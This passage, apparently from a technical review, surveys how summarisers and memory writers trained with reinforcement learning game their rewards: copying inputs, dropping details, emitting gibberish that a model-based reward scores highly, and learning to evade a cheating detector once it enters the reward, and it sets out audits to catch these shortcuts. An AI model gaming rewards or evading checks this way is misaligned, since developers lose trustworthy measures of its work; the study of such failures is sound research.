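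Before training, the model's main fault was that it often failed to stop writing, and training largely fixed this. The version trained on English examples improved from 43.3 to 44.5 on an expert-written Catalan test set. Ayguadé Domingo and colleagues do not report how often the model copied or what happened without the copy penalty, so the improvement is not evidence that the penalty works.

*MemReader* tries to discourage copying through an efficiency reward. Its model decides which parts of a conversation to store in an agent's long-term memory. If the output has $L$ characters and the limit is $L_{\max}$, it earns

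$$r_{\text{eff}} = 1 - \frac{L}{L_{\max}}$$

up to the limit and a fixed penalty beyond it. In effect, this is another length penalty.

An empty output would get the highest efficiency reward. Other parts of the reward discourage empty outputs, including one that compares the model's sequence of actions with the sequence a stronger model would take. After reinforcement learning, average token use per extraction fell from 963 to 922 on one benchmark but rose from 784 to 1,950 on another. *MemReader* reports neither how much text was copied nor results for a version trained without the efficiency reward.

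Duplicate penalties address a different kind of copying. *CMI-Mem* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to add entries to a memory after each session of a conversation. One penalty (weight 0.3) applies when the model adds the same content more than once in a session. Another (weight 0.5) applies when it repeats entries verbatim or nearly verbatim across sessions. Both compare entries with one another, so a model could copy each session into memory once without triggering either.

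Another part of the reward does discourage copying a whole session, although it has a different purpose. The training program represents the session and the new entry as vectors, removes what existing memories already explain, and measures the cosine similarity $s$ of the remainders. The score for this part is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(s-0.35)^2}{2 \times 0.15^2}\right)$$

The score is highest at a similarity of 0.35. An entry identical to the session would have a similarity of 1 and score about 0.0001, losing nearly all of this component, which makes up 30 per cent of the combined reward. A sentence copied from a long session might have a similarity near 0.35 and score well, so this rule discourages copying the whole session more than copying extracts.

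Wang and colleagues report that the full system reached 68.5 per cent accuracy on a long-term memory benchmark. When they replaced the peaked score with the raw similarity, accuracy fell to 67.75 per cent, or three fewer correct answers out of 400. They did not test the system without the duplicate penalties.

### Rewarding only relevant copying

Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Copy Less, Ground More*, allow copying if the copied text is relevant. They study models that reason in writing before answering a question about a long input, and that copy much of the input into their reasoning. They report results for DeepSeek-V3.2 on arithmetic problems hidden in 64,000 tokens of text. When less than 40 per cent of the ten-token runs in its reasoning came from the input, its accuracy was 55 to 64 per cent. With more copying, accuracy fell to 11 per cent and eventually to zero, while the reasoning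 grew from about 21,000 tokens to more than 58,000.

Correct solutions contained more text from the passages needed for the answer and less from the rest. The researchers built this into a reward called GEAR:

$$R = R_{\text{acc}} + 0.1\,O_{\text{key}} - 0.3\,O_{\text{other}}$$

$R_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. $O_{\text{key}}$ is the share of three-token runs in the reasoning that also occur in the relevant passages, and $O_{\text{other}}$ is the share that occur only in the rest of the input. Suppose the relevant passages make up 5 per cent of the input and share no wording with the rest. Reasoning copied evenly from the whole input would lower the reward by 0.3 × 0.95 − 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.28. Reasoning that was half quotation from the relevant passages and half new text would raise it by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

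Neither overlap term worked alone. The table gives the average scores of Qwen3.5-9B on four benchmarks with inputs of up to 32,000 tokens.

| Reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 78.5 |
| Accuracy and relevant overlap | 73.4 |
| Accuracy and penalty for other overlap | 72.0 |
| All three | 81.3 |

In a larger model, rewarding relevant overlap without the penalty lengthened the reasoning on one benchmark from 2,808 to 5,727 tokens. Fang and colleagues attribute this to copying from all parts of the input. Repeating the relevant passages could also explain the increase, because $O_{\text{key}}$ is a share of the reasoning and repetition raises that share. With all three terms, the reasoning shrank to 2,066 tokens, and the share of copied three-token runs fell from 35.7 to 27.0 per cent.

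This approach could suit summaries that need exact wording, because it accepts a copied drug dose but penalises a copied letterhead. It would also discourage copying the opening of a document unless the opening was relevant. But it requires labels for the relevant passages. Fang and colleagues create these by choosing one to three short passages from a document, having a model write a question about them, and keeping the question only if those passages are enough to answer it. A passage irrelevant to one question may be essential to another, so a summariser that must serve many unknown questions would need labels covering all of them. GEAR has been used only on reasoning, so its effect on summaries is unknown.

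### Avoiding mistakes by leaving things out

Before the recent work on copying, researchers had found that rewarding consistency could make summaries less informative. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) trained models to write one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. The reward was a separate classifier's log-probability that the article *entails* the summary, meaning that the summary follows from the article. A KL penalty kept each model close to a version trained on reference summaries.

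With a weak KL penalty, the share of the largest model's summaries that the classifier judged entailed rose from 64 to 95 per cent. The summaries shrank from 21.7 to 17.7 tokens. Density, which measures the length of copied fragments, rose only from 0.79 to 0.98, so the model had not started copying long passages.

Instead, the summaries often became less specific. Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases in which the classifier's verdict changed during training, mostly from unsupported to supported. In 27, the summary had dropped a detail such as a place, a time or the reason for an arrest. In 13, it had replaced a specific statement with a broader one, such as "landed in Florida" with "returned to Earth". The smallest model, with 220 million parameters, learned to write summaries half as long as the references.

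People nevertheless rated the large model's shorter summaries higher on several measures. The share they judged fully supported by the article rose from 27 to 57 per cent, the share they judged to contain the important information from 62 to 78 per cent, and the share they judged concise from 35 to 61 per cent. The reference summaries often contained facts missing from the articles, so the original model had learned to add such facts too, and removing invented details can improve a summary. A model trained on better references would benefit less from shortening its summaries, because more of the details it removed would be accurate.

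Pham and colleagues review later studies which found that factuality rewards based only on precision favour short answers with little detail. Their own results with the KL penalty fit this pattern. The models wrote fewer unsupported sentences, but three of the four also wrote fewer supported ones.

### Gibberish and private codes

If a language model calculates the reward, the summariser might learn to write text that scores well but means nothing to people. The blog post *Poirot Confronts Goodhart* gives a detailed example, in which a 1.7-billion-parameter model summarised coding agents' histories. Its reward was the probability that a frozen model assigned to the summary given the original history.

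After 10 training steps, the summaries looked plausible but contained invented error messages. By step 30, the model was repeating the name of a program component, "FilteringBoundLogger". By step 90 it was writing strings of digits, and by step 190 it was writing rows of dashes and quotation marks, which earned one of the highest rewards in the run. Repetition scores well under this reward because the next token is easy to predict once a pattern has started.

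Subtracting the summary's log-probability without the original from the reward prevented gibberish in all four runs that used it, because text that is equally predictable with or without the original then gets no reward. But the summaries still got worse. Between steps 30 and 70, the average reward rose from 1.00 to 1.67, while a judge's rating of the summaries' faithfulness fell from 3.0 to 1.5 out of 5.

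These rewards measured how predictable the summary was, rather than what a reader could do with it. The post also reports a test of the opposite direction, which rewarded summaries that made the original history easier to predict. Reward and quality then seemed to rise and fall together, and the post concludes that this reward has no easy exploit. One unstable run with four samples per group is too little evidence for that conclusion. Applied Compute used a reward of the same general kind, and its summariser learned to copy the opening of a patient record.

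Unlike gibberish, a private code would carry real information that only the reader could decode. None of these experiments demonstrates one. The closest example is Applied Compute's abbreviated notes, which a doctor could probably still read.

Freezing the reader makes it harder for the summariser to develop a new code, because the reader can use only conventions it has already learned. If the two were trained together, they could develop new conventions, and a reward based only on the reader's answers would not discourage this.

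### Measuring what each penalty leaves open

Closing off one shortcut strengthens the incentive to use another, so the developer must list the likely shortcuts and measure each one. Pham and colleagues count a trained model as having taken a shortcut if its copy share, vacuous share or refusal rate is more than 3 percentage points above the starting model's, or if its answers are less than 85 per cent as long as that model's. By this rule, 55 of 60 results from the three alternative training methods they compared showed a shortcut, while none of the 20 from Authored-Sentence Credit did. Raising the 3-point margin to 10 points still left 29 of the 60 flagged.

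The rule can miss problems because it checks each quantity in only one direction. Authored-Sentence Credit almost eliminated refusals in Qwen3.5-9B, and the models trained with it answered most of the questions that the starting models had been right to decline. In 181 comparisons between such an answer and the refusal it replaced, the judge usually preferred the refusal. The rule doesn't count this as a shortcut, because it checks only for an increase in refusals. It also checks only for answers that are too short, so a summariser that paraphrased its entire input could pass every test.

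## Checks that reveal copying

An audit for copying can begin with measurements that need only the inputs and the summaries. Tests with a reader model come next because they take more compute, and human review of samples comes last. Three invented summarisers of patient records illustrate what each check detects. The full copier reproduces the whole record, typically 10,000 tokens. The prefix copier reproduces the first 500 tokens. The compressor fills 500 tokens with the most important lines from anywhere in the record, and it copies them word for word because rewording a dose or a test result is risky.

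### Length and copied text during training

Developers can log the length ratio and copy share of every summary the model writes during training, with almost no extra computation. The distributions reveal more than the averages. In the earlier mixed test set, the copier's total output was 0.32 times its total input, but a histogram of the individual ratios would have one spike at 1 and another at 0.1.

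Logging where in the input the copied passages come from also helps, because the compressor copies from all over the record, while the prefix copier copies only from the first 5 per cent.

Training logs should record the length of each output before it is truncated. *CoRe*, a system that rewrites search queries for a video platform (unrelated to the document condenser *CORE*), scored each rewrite only after cutting it at a token limit. The reward therefore did not penalise text beyond the limit, and the reward figures did not reflect the growing length.

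Neither number proves a fault. The compressor has a copy share of 1 for a good reason, and a summariser that copies its whole input but replaces words with synonyms can have a copy share of zero.

### Output length against input length

A plot of summary length against input length is just as easy to make. The full copier's points lie on the diagonal, since each extra token of input adds a token of output. The prefix copier's points follow the diagonal up to 500 tokens and then stay flat. The compressor's points may do the same, because it need not shorten a record that already fits the limit. The plot therefore reveals full copying but not prefix copying.

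Some growth in length is legitimate, because a patient with two illnesses needs a longer note than a patient with one. The plot is easiest to interpret when the documents are all of one kind, because the amount of important material per page varies less.

A flat line can also come from a faulty measurement. *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (Fei, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model at Tencent to write long-term memories for AI assistants. At one point, the number of stored entries seemed to level off because the function meant to read the whole memory was returning only part of it, up to a default limit.

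### Trivial baselines

The next check gives the reader four baselines that take no skill to produce: the full input, its opening cut to the summary's length, random sentences of the same total length, and no text. Suppose the reader answers 90 per cent of questions correctly with the full input, 40 per cent with either the 500-token opening or 500 tokens of random sentences, and 25 per cent with no text. The prefix copier also scores 40 per cent, because its output is identical to the opening, while the compressor scores 88 per cent.

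*Linear-Time Context Compression with State-Space Encoding* (2026) reports results on a scale from 0, the score with no context, to 100, the score with the full context. With $a_S$, $a_A$ and $a_0$ as the reader's accuracy with the summary, the full input and nothing, the scale is

$$100 \times \frac{a_S - a_0}{a_A - a_0}$$

The compressor gets 97 on this scale and the prefix copier 23.

Without the empty baseline, a summary's score can include answers the reader would have got right anyway. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later*, found that a reader with an empty memory scored 81.4 per cent on a four-option test about long conversations. A memory that scored 85 per cent on that test would have added less than 4 points. With harder wrong options, the empty-memory score fell to 60.2 per cent.

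Comparing a summary with the opening of the input, or with random parts of it, shows whether the summariser has selected anything. Bei, Arbuzov and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compression Is Not One Thing*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite passages as terse statements such as "Barack Obama @born Honolulu". A smaller model then answered questions that required combining several facts. On three datasets, it scored 15.1 to 18.8 points higher with these statements than with the same length of text from the start of the passages, and 16.3 to 20.2 points higher than with random tokens. Random tokens are an easier baseline to beat than random sentences because they are harder to read.

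Each baseline requires one more run of the reader over the test set. A summariser that copies its whole input scores the same as the full input, but it also scores the same as random sentences of equal length, because 10,000 tokens of sentences from a 10,000-token record are the whole record.

### Comparing at equal length

Two summarisers are hard to compare if one writes longer summaries. Napoles, Van Durme and Callison-Burch, in *Evaluating sentence compression*, re-examined a published comparison of two systems that shorten sentences. People had rated the first system higher for preserving meaning (3.76 against 3.50 out of 5), but it kept 78 per cent of the words while the second kept 69 per cent. When both kept 64 per cent, the second scored higher (3.94 against 3.83), though the difference was not statistically significant.

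Summary length can also distort automatic scores. Sun and colleagues compared a system that extracts sentences with a version that also shortens them. The extracted summaries averaged 82 words and scored 0.409 on ROUGE-1, while the shortened ones averaged 43 words and scored 0.362. But the shortened summaries scored 1.47 times as high as random sentences of the same length, compared with 1.38 times for the longer ones. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) found two summarisers with very similar ROUGE-1 scores, although one wrote about 40 per cent more than the other.

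The simplest way to equalise length is to cut every output to the same number of tokens. *GACC-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models compress text for a stated goal, keeps only the first tokens of any output that exceeds its budget. This turns the full copier into the prefix copier, which lowers its accuracy from 90 to 40 per cent.

However, cutting summaries to the same length puts those written to be longer at a disadvantage. Bei and colleagues also compared their terse statements with ordinary prose summaries cut to the same length. On the hardest dataset, the statements scored 11.9 points higher. The cut summaries kept about half as many names as the statements, while the uncut ones, which were 1.59 times as long, kept 78 per cent as many. The cutting may therefore account for part of the 11.9-point gap. It is fairer to have each system write to the same limit, if the systems can do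 so.

When people judge the summaries, researchers can instead instruct them to allow for length, as in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, or correct for length statistically afterwards, as in OpenAI's 2020 study of Reddit summaries.

The most informative comparison is a plot of accuracy against length for several budgets. Suppose the compressor scores 70 per cent with 100 tokens, 88 with 500 and 89 with 2,000, while the full copier scores 90 with 10,000. Napoles and colleagues would call one system better only if it scores higher at the same length, or at least as high with less text. By that rule, neither system is better, and the user has to decide whether 2 points more than the 500-token summary are worth another 9,500 tokens. Plotting the curve may require a separate training run for each budget.

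### Long inputs and late facts

The audit should include inputs far longer than the output limit, with questions about the last tenth of each input. A summariser that copies only the start of its input will leave that part out, so a reader who sees only the summary can only guess the answers.

Questions about the end of a record may be harder or easier than questions about the beginning, so a better test uses two versions of the same record, one with a paragraph about a penicillin allergy near the start and the other with that paragraph near the end. Any drop in accuracy then comes from the paragraph's position. The reader should also answer from both full versions, in case it has trouble itself with facts that appear late.

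The questions must also depend on the text. Yao and colleagues gave their reader two shortened texts with equal numbers of sentences, one with the evidence for a claim and one without it. Including the evidence raised accuracy by 50.0 points on a fact-checking dataset but only 17.8 points on claims about clinical trials. The clinical claims would be a weaker test for lost facts, because the reader often reached the right verdict without the marked evidence.

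Questions about facts late in the input don't expose a summariser that copies the whole input, because its output includes every fact. They also don't expose one that copies only the beginning and the end, so some questions should cover facts from the middle. Writing the questions takes the most effort.

### Padding the input

Another test is to add irrelevant text to the input, such as 10,000 tokens from a printer manual, and run the summariser again. A good summary should hardly change, while the full copier's output grows by 10,000 tokens, so the test needs no reader. Putting the irrelevant text before the record also exposes the prefix copier, because its summary will now be about printers.

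A summariser might leave out a passage inserted from a printer manual, because it is easy to distinguish from the rest of the input, and still copy every line of the real record. Inserting routine entries from similar records, such as normal temperature readings, is a harder test.

Length alone doesn't show whether a summariser has shortened and kept irrelevant text. Fei and colleagues test for this with *trap questions* about things that do not belong in memory, such as an assistant's generic encouragement. The right answer is that the memory contains no such record. Their reward also penalises the tokens added to memory per token of input. The penalty is zero up to a lower threshold and reaches its maximum at an upper one. Halfway between them it is only 18 per cent of the maximum, so moderate growth is penalised only lightly.

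### Reading samples

People should read some summaries beside their inputs, including a random sample and those with the highest and lowest length ratios and copy shares. The patient-record summary that Applied Compute published breaks off in the middle of a date, which averages would not reveal. Reading also catches problems nobody thought to measure, such as answers in the wrong language. But checking 20 summaries properly takes more than a working day, at half an hour per record.

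The table applies the audit to the three invented summarisers.

| Measurement | Full copier | Prefix copier | Compressor | Singles out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length ratio | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Full copier |
| Copy share | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |
| Source of the copied text | Whole record | First 5% | Whole record | Prefix copier |
| Output when a long input doubles | Doubles | Unchanged | Unchanged | Full copier |
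| Reader's accuracy (90% with the full record) | 90% | 40% | 88% | Prefix copier |
| Gain over random sentences of equal length | 0 | 0 | 48 points | Compressor |
| Accuracy with outputs cut to 500 tokens | 40% | 40% | 88% | Compressor |
| Accuracy on facts in the last tenth | 90% | 25% | 88% | Prefix copier |
| Extra output after 10,000 tokens of padding | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | Full copier |
| Reading the output without the record | Far too long | Short, plausible | Short, plausible | Full copier |

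If a 2-point gap in accuracy is within the noise of the test, no single measurement separates all three. A reviewer who also read the records could tell them apart, but only for a small sample. The length ratio and the source of the copied text together identify them with almost no effort.

Those two checks would still miss a summariser that copied every twentieth sentence, because its length ratio is 0.05 and its text comes from the whole record. The comparison with random sentences would catch it.

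### When the reader improves too

If training updates the reader along with the summariser, better answers may come from better reading. Fei and colleagues make this argument against earlier systems that train both. Suppose joint training raises accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent. Testing every combination of old and new models shows which one improved:

| | Old reader | New reader |
|---|---|---|
| Old summariser | 70% | 79% |
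| New summariser | 71% | 80% |

In this invented case, the new reader accounts for 9 of the 10 points. Joint training could also encourage copying if the reader gets better at using long inputs.

Hy-Memory avoids the problem by training only the model that writes the memory. A frozen answer model receives the question and whatever a search retrieves from the memory. A frozen judge compares the answer with a reference but is not given the memory, so any gain in reward must come through the memory.

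The trained writer averaged 55.5 per cent across four memory frameworks, compared with 47.7 per cent before training and 54.6 per cent for Claude Opus 5. On EverMemOS, a framework not used in training, the writer scored 56.9 per cent and Opus 5 scored 54.0. The writer led by only 0.01 and 0.02 points on two other frameworks. Fei and colleagues did not train a version with a changing reader, so they did not test their argument for freezing the reader.

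### Answering from the memory alone

Even with a fixed reader, an agent can answer correctly without help from its notes. *AWM* (Answerable Working Memory; Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that searches page images of a long document, writes a short note of what it found after each retrieval and then answers a question. Because the agent still has the page images when it answers, a correct answer doesn't show that its notes were good.

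One test gives a frozen reader, Qwen3-14B, only the question and the finished memory. The untrained agent answered 172 of 500 questions correctly, but for 43 of those (25.0 per cent) the reader could not answer from the memory. When the agent received the right pages and did not have to search, this happened for 77 of its 181 correct answers (42.5 per cent).

They also varied the memory while keeping everything else the same. The reader answered 2.6 per cent of the questions with an empty memory, 30.2 per cent with the agent's own memory, and 44.8 per cent with one that GPT-4o wrote from the right pages. The low score for the empty memory shows that the reader seldom guessed or relied on prior knowledge.

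Zhou and colleagues then added the test to the reward. A correct answer scores 2 if the memory supports it and 0 if it doesn't. A wrong answer scores −0.1 if the memory was sufficient and −1 if it wasn't. The table compares three versions of the agent on the full benchmark.

| Training | Reader's accuracy from memory alone | Correct answers with an insufficient memory |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38.5% | 17.7% |
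| Imitation, then GRPO on answers | 42.5% | 19.9% |
| Imitation, then GRPO on answers and memory | 44.5% | 17.2% |

The improvement is modest and uneven. For questions about tables, the share of correct answers with an insufficient memory rose from 15.2 to 23.9 per cent when the reward included the memory. Zhou and colleagues used the same Qwen3-14B reader in training and testing, and tried no other.

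The test measures whether the memory is sufficient, but not whether it is short. An agent that pasted every page into its memory would pass if the reader could handle the length, and the reward has no term to discourage this. The agent's format limits each finding to 40 words but doesn't limit the number of findings. The test is therefore most useful alongside a length ratio.

### Other readers and later questions

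A summariser may learn habits that suit only the reader it trained with. Testing it with other readers exposes those habits. The memory writer that Tang and colleagues trained also helped five readers it had not trained with. Microsoft's Phi-4, for example, scored 46.6 on scientific papers with a memory and 38.3 without one. In *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026), coding agents benefited from memories that other models had written, though less than from their own.

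Memories that are not text transfer less well. *Delta N-gram* (2026) trains a writer to store information in a table inside a language model. A writer trained for one version of the model kept less than a fifth of the benefit when used with another version.

An average can also hide disagreement between readers. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) gave the same memories to two unrelated models as readers. The overall result was in the same direction for both, but of the 105 cases in which a memory changed either reader's performance, it helped both in only 55. Adding a second reader does little to detect copying, though, because any competent model can read a copied text.

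Questions written after the summary test whether it is useful beyond the tasks it was made for. Yao and colleagues used passages that each come with several questions. A program was given one question per passage and kept the sentences it selected as necessary for answering it, up to a quarter of the passage's tokens. Accuracy on that question was 11.4 points higher than after deleting sentences at random. Accuracy on the other questions was 0.4 points lower, which is not a detectable difference.

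Summaries in a model's own words had the same weakness. Two models' general summaries beat random sentences by 7.6 and 10.9 points on the later questions. When the models wrote for the known question instead, one scored 2.9 points below random sentences and the other showed no detectable gain. The result depends on the task. In records of a customer-service agent's work, keeping what the next step needed also raised accuracy on later steps by 22.3 points over random deletion. Accuracy was measured by whether the reader could pick the right order or product number.

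A summariser that copies only the start of a record struggles to answer questions asked later if they cover the whole record. One that copies the entire record can answer them all, so this check also needs a measure of summary length.

### Checking a summary against its source

Some tools check each statement in a summary against the input. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) describes one for agents that compact their history. It splits a summary into entries and retrieves relevant tool outputs. A judge model then estimates the probability that each entry contains information from those outputs or from the previous summary. The tool deletes entries that score below 0.5.

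Of the 35 failed runs analysed, 29 failed because the agent carried out a particular summary entry, and no tool output supported 22 of those entries. In one case, a user had asked the agent to reply to a friend with movie titles "as per their request". In the summary, this became an instruction to send the movie list, and the agent sent every title it had found. On a benchmark of simulated phone apps, deleting unsupported entries raised the share of tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved in all three runs from 64.3 to 73.2 per cent. With the full history, the share was 78.6 per cent.

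The check works best with a separate judge. In three of four settings, results were worse when the model that wrote the summaries also judged them than when nothing was deleted. That model changed its verdict on 8.6 per cent of entries when asked the same questions again, compared with 2.1 per cent for the separate judge.

This method tests where a statement came from. Copied text comes from the input, so both copiers would pass almost perfectly. A source check helps catch invented statements, but it needs the other checks too. Used as a reward, it would favour copying for the reason Pham and colleagues found with their faithfulness checker.

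### Keeping a check out of the reward

A check loses value as evidence once training rewards passing it. Suppose 10 per cent of summaries are copies, and a check passes 95 per cent of good summaries but only 5 per cent of copies. Among the summaries that pass, the share of copies is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.05}{0.10 \times 0.05 + 0.90 \times 0.95} \approx 0.006$$

Now suppose the summariser is penalised in training for failing the check, and it learns to change a few words in each copy so that 90 per cent of copies pass. If copies are still 10 per cent of all summaries, they make up 9.5 per cent of the summaries that pass. The check catches far fewer copies than before, although the summariser copies just as often.

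Not every check fails this way. In *hacktrace* (2026), a model trained to write code learned to evade a cheating detector based on word frequencies, but a detector that used the model's internal states still worked well after training. The penalised score improves in both cases, so developers can't use it to tell whether a detector still works.

*SUMONE* includes summary length in its reward, so short summaries are no longer independent evidence of good selection. The same applies to Hy-Memory's trap questions, which are also part of its reward. Including them is reasonable, since a reward without them would favour storing everything, but the audit then needs a different check.

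Late-fact questions, answered by a reader that took no part in training, are a good check to keep outside the reward because the summariser has to find the facts to pass. Developers also need to be careful about how often they use these questions, because picking the best of many checkpoints by the same questions is a weak form of training on them. Some records and questions are therefore worth setting aside until the final model is ready.
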